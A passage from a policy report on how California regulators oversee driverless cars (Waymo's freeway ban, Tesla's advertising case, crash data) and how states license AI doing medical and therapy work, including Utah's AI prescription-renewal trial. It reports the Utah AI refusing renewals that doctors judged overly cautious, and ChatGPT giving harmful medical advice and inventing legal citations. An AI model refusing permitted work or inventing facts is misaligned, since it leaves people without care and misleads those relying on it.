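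Under the CPUC's general rules, a company that wants to keep its data private must claim confidentiality and justify the claim. In 2023, San Francisco asked for a list settling in advance which kinds of data were public. In its 2024 decision, the CPUC postponed the question until companies had filed complete claims covering the new categories. In February 2026, the city was still asking for the list, and for an early ruling on stoppages in particular.

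Tesla has resisted disclosure more than Waymo. Tesla (2025) argued that even an operational design domain could contain trade secrets, because it might reveal how a car behaves near its limits. It warned that mandatory publication could drive companies out of California, and it opposed publishing airports' permission letters. In the same filing, Tesla reported more than 40,000 rides in California and three crashes reported to NHTSA, none of which it blamed on its driving software. It said almost all of the rides used the software at some point, which could mean for one mile or the whole trip. Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) observes that the reporting rules Tesla opposed could show how often the cars use the software.

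In its September 2026 draft, the CPUC proposed publishing driving limits for two more of its programmes, despite Tesla's objection. Updates would be due within one business day of any change the DMV approves. The draft did not settle who may see stoppage records.

Some of the companies' concerns are reasonable. The times and places of individual trips could identify passengers and show competitors where demand is strongest. Companies also worry that people will misread raw figures, for example by treating every stop as a danger. The case for confidentiality is weaker for a car stopped on a public street, because anyone nearby can see it and there is no driver whose privacy needs protecting. The commission could publish the time, place and length of each stoppage without naming riders, and keep trip-level data confidential or release it in aggregate.

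A decision in favour of disclosure may still not produce any data. Uber and Lyft fought over their annual reports to the CPUC for more than a decade. In July 2025 a proposed decision found that they had not justified keeping most of their trip data for 2022 to 2024 secret, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority supported that conclusion. The commissioners voted that August to release safety data on the two companies. The following June, Rosenfeld (2026) reported in *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn't* that the commission had still not done so. In October a local transport leader again called for the figures on collisions and assaults (Rosenfeld, 2026, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*). A disclosure rule for driverless cars would need a publication date and automatic release of the data if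 the commission misses it.

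## Restricting a permit and judging the results

A regulator needs to be able to respond in proportion to a danger. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the California DMV asked the company to halve its driverless fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, because the department's rules offered little between a warning and a suspension. Cruise agreed, but two months later the department suspended its driverless permits. The April 2026 rules filled part of that gap by letting the DMV limit a fleet's size, speed, locations or weather conditions when public safety requires it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

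### From a police notice to revocation

The mildest measure is a notice of noncompliance. When a driverless car makes an illegal turn, a police officer has no driver to ticket, but since 1 July 2026, under a law the Legislature passed in 2024, the officer can send a notice to the manufacturer. The notice carries no fine and suits a single error that put nobody in immediate danger. Notices become more useful as they accumulate, because ten about the same manoeuvre point to a fault in the software.

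A restriction suits a fault that the agency can tie to a particular condition, such as fog, high speed or one type of road. The rest of the service keeps running, so the agency can act early without punishing a whole company for one defect. A cap on fleet size suits problems that grow with the number of cars, such as blocked junctions during a power cut or too few remote staff.

Suspension makes sense when the agency cannot determine the extent of the danger or cannot rely on what the company tells it. The second reason applied to Cruise, because keeping its cars off certain streets would not have made its account of the crash more reliable. At the end of 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* required the DMV to give 30 days' written notice before suspending a deployment permit on grounds such as lapsed insurance or misleading information in the application.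 The department could suspend a permit immediately when safety was at stake, as it did with Cruise.

Revocation ends the permit, and the company has to apply for a new one from the beginning. In May 2022 the DMV revoked the driverless car company Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers because Pony.ai had failed to monitor the drivers' driving records. Monitoring those records is a basic duty of any test permit holder, and limiting where or how fast the cars could drive would not have fixed the failure.

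### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. The journalist Andrew Hawkins, quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), wrote that the industry had long expected freeways to be easier than city streets because they have no jaywalkers or left turns across oncoming traffic. Freeway service eventually ran in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

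On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April the same thing happened five times. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, gives two possible causes. The software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone.

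The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. The recall report describes this as the company's own decision. But KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, referring to "prior restrictions" after the May incidents, so the department may also have had a part in it.

On 8 June Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The filing of 17 June described the fix only in general terms, but an amended version of 2 July gave details. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Every affected car had the update by 29 June.

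Waymo told the regulator that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but press reports put the return about a month later. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it on 29 July. Both dates could be right if the cars first drove on freeways without public passengers, though neither account confirms that.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on purpose, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

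On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The order became public only on 17 November, so for six days other road users and other states' officials had no notice of the hazard the department had identified.

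Waymo described the incidents as largely isolated and pointed out that the November entries to Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. This is weak reassurance, because even if none of the 16 entries since April had ended in a collision, that would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a collision risk above about 17 percent per entry. The DMV's better reason to act was not the number of incidents but that they continued after Waymo had identified the defect and updated every car.

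The restriction closely matched the fault. Waymo's cars still drive on surface streets, where the company provides more than half a million trips a week, though MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) predicted longer journeys for some riders. The DMV has authority only in California, but Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin while it reviewed its performance. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The driverless cars were still off freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen, and neither Waymo nor the DMV had announced a return by early December.

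### The DMV's case against Tesla's advertising

The DMV also licenses every company that makes or sells cars in California, including cars with no automation. It used those ordinary licences to challenge how Tesla described its software.

In July 2022 the DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer's and dealer's licences. It argued that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers, because a driver had to supervise the system constantly. It also objected to marketing text about trips that needed no action from the person in the driver's seat. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. In December the DMV accepted that the marketing was misleading. It put the suspension of the manufacturer's licence on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before the suspension of the dealer's licence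 would begin.

Tesla had already renamed one product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and that the DMV would not suspend Tesla's licences. Tesla therefore avoided a halt to its sales in the state, as Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) also notes.

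An agency can sometimes influence an AI product through a licence that a company needs for something else. Tesla's supervised system needs no autonomous vehicle permit, but Tesla cannot sell cars without a dealer's licence. The threat of a month without sales in California evidently worked. Suspending the manufacturer's licence would have been a much blunter step, because it covers Tesla's factory in Fremont, where the workers had no say in the advertising.

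The Tesla case took more than three and a half years from accusation to correction, and Tesla kept selling cars under the disputed names throughout, while the DMV restricted Waymo within six days of the Burlingame incident. The difference is partly legal, because taking away a company's ordinary licence requires a full hearing, but the DMV can restrict an autonomous vehicle permit first and review the evidence later. The Tesla outcome was also narrower, since the company changed its wording but did not have to change how the software drives or checks that drivers are paying attention.

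### Getting a permit back

To return to freeways in California, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will then decide whether to allow it, but has set no deadline or numerical test.

This gives the DMV a check on new software that its ordinary rules don't provide. The recall report suggests that in the summer Waymo's own committees judged whether the update was good enough, but now Waymo has to convince someone outside the company.

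The rule for crash-free miles also shows how much evidence would be convincing. If test cars with specialists at the wheel handled 3,000 closures correctly, the DMV could be 95 percent confident that the software fails less than about once in 1,000 closures. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 closures a night could still enter one about every ten days. The DMV therefore needs to know how often the cars meet closures as well as how often they fail, and it would have to restart the count after any major software change during the test.

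A full suspension of Waymo's DMV permits would also have stopped its CPUC authorisation, but the DMV only restricted the permits, and paid rides on city streets continued without a new CPUC decision. The case therefore did not test the power that the proposed Track 1A decision would give CPUC staff to restore an authorisation. It is unclear whether the commissioners approved that power in their December vote.

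Staff can reasonably make the decision when the fault was mechanical and the DMV has already checked the repair, since a commission vote would take weeks longer and add little information. Leaving it to staff is harder to defend when the company misled its regulators, because the decision then depends on whether the company's conduct justifies trusting it again. San Francisco's agencies had good grounds for wanting commissioners to make that judgement in public. The CPUC could adopt a rule requiring a commission vote on every suspension that involved false or missing information.

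### What the crash records show

The largest body of evidence on driverless safety comes from Waymo itself. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. It compares crashes on those miles with police-reported crashes of human-driven cars in the same counties, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most.

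| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The reduction is largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169.

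Waymo employees produced the analysis, and the company published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Outsiders can check part of the work because the crash data come from federally required reports and Waymo releases its mileage. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead. It found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the age of other people's cars is unlikely to explain much of the result.

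Waymo adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward because federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the human rate falls to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82 percent to about 74 percent. Waymo's advantage is just as strong in the serious-injury and airbag figures, which are not adjusted this way.

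Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a taxi with nobody inside has no passengers to injure. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and carried passengers for 32.3 million of them, or just over half. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag figures show a similar reduction.

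Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises a different problem in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so an average over many years may not describe the cars now on the road. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. Quartz (2026) reported just over 220 million miles through March, so about 50 million of the 271 million came in the next three months. Human drivers would have nearly 190 injury crashes over 50 million miles, so Waymo could publish a separate comparison for each quarter, and a regulator could require one.

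Quartz also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, but many passengers would otherwise have ridden with a sober professional. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing its cars with taxis. Remote staff also support the cars, so a company with fewer or less capable staff might not match Waymo's record.

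Waymo limits its comparison to surface streets because it has too few freeway miles, so the reductions it cites do not directly apply to the service that the DMV restricted.

It is also too early to say much about deaths. Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles, but the company doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable comparison.

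The evidence on injuries, though, is strong. Waymo would need to have missed most of its injury crashes, or overstated the injury crash rate for human drivers several times over, for its cars to be no safer than the average driver on the streets they serve. This conclusion does not apply to other companies' cars.

### Permit states and permissive states

Cars may have improved for reasons other than the permits. Waymo's figures allow a rough comparison between California, which requires two state permits, and three areas in states that required little permission for most of the period.

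| Area | Miles driven, millions | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The two Californian areas together had about 0.76 injury crashes per million miles, and the other three had about 0.57. The gap is just small enough that chance alone could explain it. Compared with human drivers, however, California had the larger reduction, 84 percent against 77 percent elsewhere, mainly because people in San Francisco crash so often. Supporters and opponents of permits could each cite a favourable figure from the same table.

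Neither number isolates the effect of a permit, because Waymo drives in all five areas with much the same software. Any improvements that California's requirements prompted would also have reached its cars in Arizona. Likewise, in the freeway case, a Californian order was followed by a pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The comparison also leaves out the companies that a permit is most likely to affect, such as those that never applied, that the DMV turned away or that lost their permits. A proper test would need crash rates for every operator, including those that work only in permissive states. The federal government collects crash reports from all of them, but calculating a rate also requires mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. Companies must report even minor contact, so the Assembly committee's figure of 927 crashes reported by autonomous vehicle companies in twelve months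 is hard to interpret without the distance driven and the severity of each crash.

Particular decisions are therefore the best evidence that permits matter. In November 2026 the DMV removed a hazard that Waymo's own recall had not fixed. Nobody knows whether Waymo would have stopped on its own, though it had done so after the April and May incidents.

### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars prevent injuries, each month that a regulator delays them allows injuries they would have prevented. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

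Waymo's cars had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. Waymo's 2026 expansion was under CPUC review for 198 days. If the expansion would have added a million miles a month from the start, it would have prevented about 20 injury crashes in that time, one or two of them serious.

That estimate assumes that every Waymo mile replaces a mile that someone would otherwise have driven. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between rides. If half the miles replaced human driving, the estimate falls to about eight injury crashes caused by the wait. If fewer than about 18 percent did, the expansion would have added crashes, even though Waymo's cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers.

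The RAND result is also based on cars that are already safer than human drivers. An agency deciding on a first permit does not yet know whether the cars are safer, and the permit process exists partly to find out. Approving every applicant early would bring forward both the benefits of good systems and the harm from bad ones. For a company with Waymo's record on city streets, the safety question is largely settled and the argument against delay is strong. That argument applies especially to the CPUC staff's unexplained 78-day wait in 2026.

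It is weak for the freeway restriction, because no crash rate for driverless cars on freeways has been published, so the loss can't be calculated. Riders can still take a Waymo on surface streets, and the people most exposed to the known fault are road workers, who did not choose to ride in one. Reimer expects people to demand that automated cars be far safer than human drivers before widely accepting them, so a worker's death in a marked construction zone could delay the technology for much longer than a few months spent proving that the repair works.

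## Licensing boards and AI that does professional work

California's DMV could order Waymo off the state's freeways because Waymo held a permit. A medical board licenses people, so it has no similar power over a company whose chatbot gives medical advice. A doctor earns a licence through a degree, examinations and supervised practice, and must stop practising if the board withdraws it.

Professional licensing fits AI systems badly. An AI system is a company's product, and thousands of copies may be talking to patients at once, so a fault can affect far more people than one careless doctor's patients. The developer can also replace the software overnight, whereas a doctor's competence usually changes slowly. Disciplining the system achieves nothing unless someone can make the company repair it or switch it off.

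States have responded by forbidding such work, by suing companies for unlicensed practice, and in Utah by allowing it under supervision.

### Forbidding the work or the title

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy in the state unless a licensed individual conducts it. The ban covers companies and explicitly includes internet-based AI, so it applies to developers that no board licenses.

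Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes if they take full responsibility for the results. They need the client's written consent if the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or produce a treatment plan that they have not approved. They also may not let it "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this ban would stop a therapist from using software that flags signs of suicidal thinking in a client's messages.

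The state's licensing department can investigate any suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. If offering a chatbot to the public is one violation, the maximum fine is trivial for a large developer. If each user counts as a separate violation, fines for a thousand users could reach $10 million.

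It is also unclear what the ban covers. The Act defines therapy as a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, but exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. The developer of a general chatbot that comforts a grieving user could argue that the chatbot does not offer therapy. The outcome would then depend largely on how the company describes its product, as it did with Tesla's supervised cars.

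By November 2026 seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots, including Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). A ban protects people from bad automated therapy, but it also removes a service that might help those who cannot find or afford a therapist. It produces no evidence about which effect is larger.

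California chose a narrower rule in *Assembly Bill No. 489* (California Legislature, 2025), which the Governor approved that October. The Act applies title protection rules to companies that develop or deploy AI. These rules let only licence holders use certain terms that imply a licence, such as "M.D.", and they cover both the companies' advertising and what their AI systems tell users. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the relevant professional board can seek a court order to stop it (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025).

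A chatbot therefore breaks California law if it introduces itself as a psychologist, but not if it gives the same advice without that claim, which limits what the Act can do about bad advice. The Act is much easier to enforce than the Illinois ban, though, because a transcript is usually enough to prove a violation. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists modest preparations for the new power, including a newsletter notice and work with the state's consumer affairs department on an enforcement code.

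### Suing for unlicensed practice

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine and its parent department used a much older law to sue Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk with customisable AI characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) seeks a court order to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully. The law allows such an order without proof that any individual was injured, so the board can act before a patient is harmed.

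It is hard to say whether a company practises medicine when its software writes the words. Character Technologies can point out that users create many of the characters, and that the service tells people the characters are not real. Free speech law may also limit the board. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less constitutional protection. The board has a much stronger case against a character that claims to be a doctor and then advises on treatment than against a chatbot that supplies general medical information anyone could publish in a book.

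Texas used consumer protection law instead. In August 2025 its Attorney General, Ken Paxton, began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Such a case depends on what the company led customers to believe, so the state doesn't have to define medical practice.

Private plaintiffs have also started to use licensing laws. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised a man on mental health treatment. These suits can compensate families only after the harm has occurred.

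Lawyers met the same problem decades earlier with ordinary software. In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas barred the sale there of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in wills and contracts, because it amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature changed the definition of legal practice to exclude software that stated conspicuously that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban. A disclaimer was therefore enough to exempt a product from regulation as legal practice, however much its users relied on it.

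In January 2023 Joshua Browder, the founder of DoNotPay, dropped a plan to feed a defendant arguments through an earpiece in traffic court, saying that state bar officials had threatened prosecution. The threat did not stop the company from selling subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, rather than a state bar, later penalised DoNotPay for claims it had not tested. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

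A lawsuit over unlicensed practice forces the company to stop if the board wins and lets it continue without conditions if the board loses. Neither outcome helps much with a system that is useful but imperfect. Only a permission with terms attached can require testing, reporting or human review.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to temporarily waive particular rules so that companies could test AI products. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot. Doctronic's AI began handling prescription renewals in January 2026.

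Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, the state's licensing division promises not to treat AI prescription renewals as unlicensed practice while Doctronic keeps to the terms. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI. Patients keep their right to sue. Federal law also technically bars AI programs from handling prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

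To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The AI system checks the prescription against a national electronic network, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It can approve another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or pass the case to a doctor. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are permitted. They include antidepressants and blood thinners, so a wrong renewal can do serious harm.

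Human review is removed in stages, much as a driverless car company removes its safety drivers. The last column of the table uses the same rule of three as the earlier calculation for crash-free miles, counting one renewal per patient.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor | Serious-error rate that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Above 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
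| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Above 0.24%, or 1 in 417, counting both phases |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on how many renewals there are |

Sampling in the third phase would catch common errors but could easily miss rare ones. Suppose the system handled 10,000 renewals a month and made a serious mistake in one of every thousand. A 5 percent sample would have only a 39 percent chance of including even one of the month's roughly ten serious mistakes. Patients' complaints and pharmacists' queries would have to reveal the rest.

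The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a score the company must reach to enter the next phase. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which leaves the company and the public with little idea of what would count as failure.

### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises five months of data that the state published in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The AI declined the other 28 percent of requests, and doctors thought 31 percent of those refusals, or about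 9 percent of all requests, were overly cautious.

These are encouraging numbers for a system that is meant to refuse when in doubt. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, also reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might see nothing wrong if it had failed to ask about a new symptom. The American College of Physicians (ACP) similarly objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to work independently.

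Comparing decisions with patients' medical records could catch some of those omissions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to records a condition of the trial, and weighed this against how often doctors renew prescriptions with incomplete information. The state later told the board that it had strengthened the requirements on records and continuity of care. The state also commissioned an independent evaluation of the company's data.

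Other early evidence is similarly mixed. After about three months, the state had received no report of a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found vulnerabilities, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits to patients.

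Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may be sensible, but the revised system would need its own record of doctors' reviews, because the reviews so far cover the more cautious version. Fierce Healthcare also reports that doctors will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase. The signed agreement instead requires them to check every case for 1,000 patients, although the office's director can amend it in writing.

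### The medical board's objection

In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only when the system was already live, and urged the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps refilling a drug without reassessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

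The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a doctor was reviewing every renewal in the first phase, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. It also criticizes the members for acting outside a public meeting. The doctor's review in the first phase is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it does not address the board's worry about later phases, when prescriptions will reach patients before any doctor has looked at them.

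The board got some of what it wanted afterwards. The office set up a joint working group with it, promised outside validation of Doctronic's data, removed one drug from the list and asked board members to help assess about 40 proposals for new trials. The board's objection concerned a real gap in the process, although boards may have a professional interest in keeping work for their members. The office could easily have shown the board the plan in October 2025, three months before the launch.

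In October 2026 Utah went further and approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the Nolla trial was one of three new trials that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review. A first prescription is riskier than a renewal because no doctor has yet established that the patient needs the drug or tolerates it.

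### Proposals to license AI like a clinician

Some health policy researchers want to turn trials like Utah's into a permanent licence. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the present system doesn't fit a language model that can discuss any symptom, because FDA review begins with a defined use. The FDA regulates clinical software as a medical device and has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks.

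In an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, Bergman describes how a licence might work for an AI system at a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The system would have to score at least as high as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. It would next treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases, as in a doctor's residency. It would then get a licence for a limited range of tasks in that clinic, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone. The licence would need renewal every one or two years.

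The examination is the weakest part of this plan. Leading language models have scored well above the pass mark on such questions since 2023, so it would exclude few of them. A human candidate with a good score also has years of hospital training that the examination doesn't measure. Supervised deployment would have to provide most of the evidence, and the table on Utah shows why its value would depend on the number of cases.

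The proposals differ on what the licence would cover. In the version that CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, describes, a developer would need a licence for the base model, the general system that products run on. But a model's behaviour in a clinic also depends on its instructions, the records it can read and the staff around it. A licence for one model in one setting, as in Bergman's example, matches the evidence better, though it would mean many more licences. Either kind would also need a rule for software updates that affect how the system makes its decisions, which the DMV's permits lack.

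Another objection comes from product law. If the FDA treats a system as a device and a state treats it as a practitioner, the two may set conflicting terms, and fifty states might each test the same model. Utah's presentation suggests dividing the work, with the FDA evaluating a system's training, the state monitoring a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing enforcing the rules afterwards. This split would meet the same difficulty as it does for driverless cars, because clinical software is both the product and the practitioner. A commentary on the licensing proposal that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted predicts that some central regulation will still be necessary, because somebody must assess a model's potential for harm before anyone uses it.

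### Who would be disciplined

Licensing influences doctors partly because they fear losing their livelihood. Software has no livelihood to lose, so the penalty must fall on a company or a person. According to Penn LDI, Bressman and colleagues propose new "digital boards" that would receive complaints about AI systems. The boards could put a system on probation, require the developer to patch it, and suspend or revoke its licence. A public database would list disciplined models and the plans for correcting them.

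Suspending a model would stop its fault everywhere at once, which no board can do with an error common among human doctors. It would also cut off every patient who depended on the model, including those it served well. A narrower restriction, like Waymo's freeway ban, would often be better, and could cover one drug or one kind of patient. The licence would also have to bind the developer. Otherwise a company could withdraw a disciplined model and release a near-copy under another name.

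Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable for an AI system's mistakes while it holds a restricted licence or does higher-risk work. Developers would become liable for lower-risk tasks that the system handles more independently. This is reasonable because the party with the most control should be liable. It is harder to defend if a hospital gives one doctor hundreds of AI decisions a day to approve, since that doctor would be blamed for decisions they had no time to check.

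Utah has not settled whether the company behind a prescribing AI bears the responsibility a doctor would. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled it either, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. If a renewal harms a patient, the family can sue, but the Division has agreed not to discipline the named prescriber, and the software has no licence to revoke. The Division can still end the agreement, which would make Doctronic subject to the ordinary law again. That is a strong sanction because Doctronic's product depends on the waiver, but it is of little use after a single serious mistake that does not justify closing the whole service.

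### What a board can demand

The table sets an ordinary professional board beside Utah's office and California's two permit agencies.

| | Professional board | Utah's AI office | California DMV | CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the permission | An individual practitioner | The company, by agreement | The vehicle's manufacturer | The passenger carrier |
| Evidence before starting | Degree, examinations, supervised practice | A safety plan, which the office vets | Test miles and a safety case | DMV permit and passenger safety plan |
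| Routine information | Licence renewals and complaints | Monthly reports and sampled cases | System failures, immobilised cars, hard braking, miles | Trips, incidents and stopped cars |
| Response to a fault | Probation, suspension or revocation; a court order against the unlicensed | Amend or end the agreement | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permit | Fine the carrier, or suspend or revoke its permit |

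Medical boards are at a disadvantage because of the law, not because of medicine. The DMV can demand data on hard braking because a company needs a DMV permit to drive. A medical board can ask a licensed doctor for records, but it must investigate an unlicensed developer from outside and usually needs a court order to stop the developer. Utah removed that disadvantage by making the waiver conditional on monthly reports. Another state could do the same by statute, with fixed stages, published pass marks and a formal role for the board before launch.

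Without such a law, boards can still reach AI through the professionals who use it, as California's SB 1011 would have reached it through electricity companies. Illinois makes therapists responsible for the output of their software, and a medical board could discipline a doctor who relied on an untested tool. Courts have similarly held lawyers responsible. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. This approach works when a professional uses the software to serve a client, but it doesn't let a board regulate a chatbot that people consult directly.

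## Building technical capacity in an existing body

The California DMV can demand a company's safety case, crash data and video, but someone in the department has to notice what is missing from them. That takes several kinds of expertise, and few people have all of them.

### What each task requires

Reviewing a safety case requires an engineer trained in system safety. The California DMV's 2026 rules make the review harder because they don't name a standard for companies to meet. The DMV reasoned that no single standard covers automated driving, so each company explains which standards and methods it used. A reviewer has to know several of these well enough to recognise when a company has chosen a lenient one.

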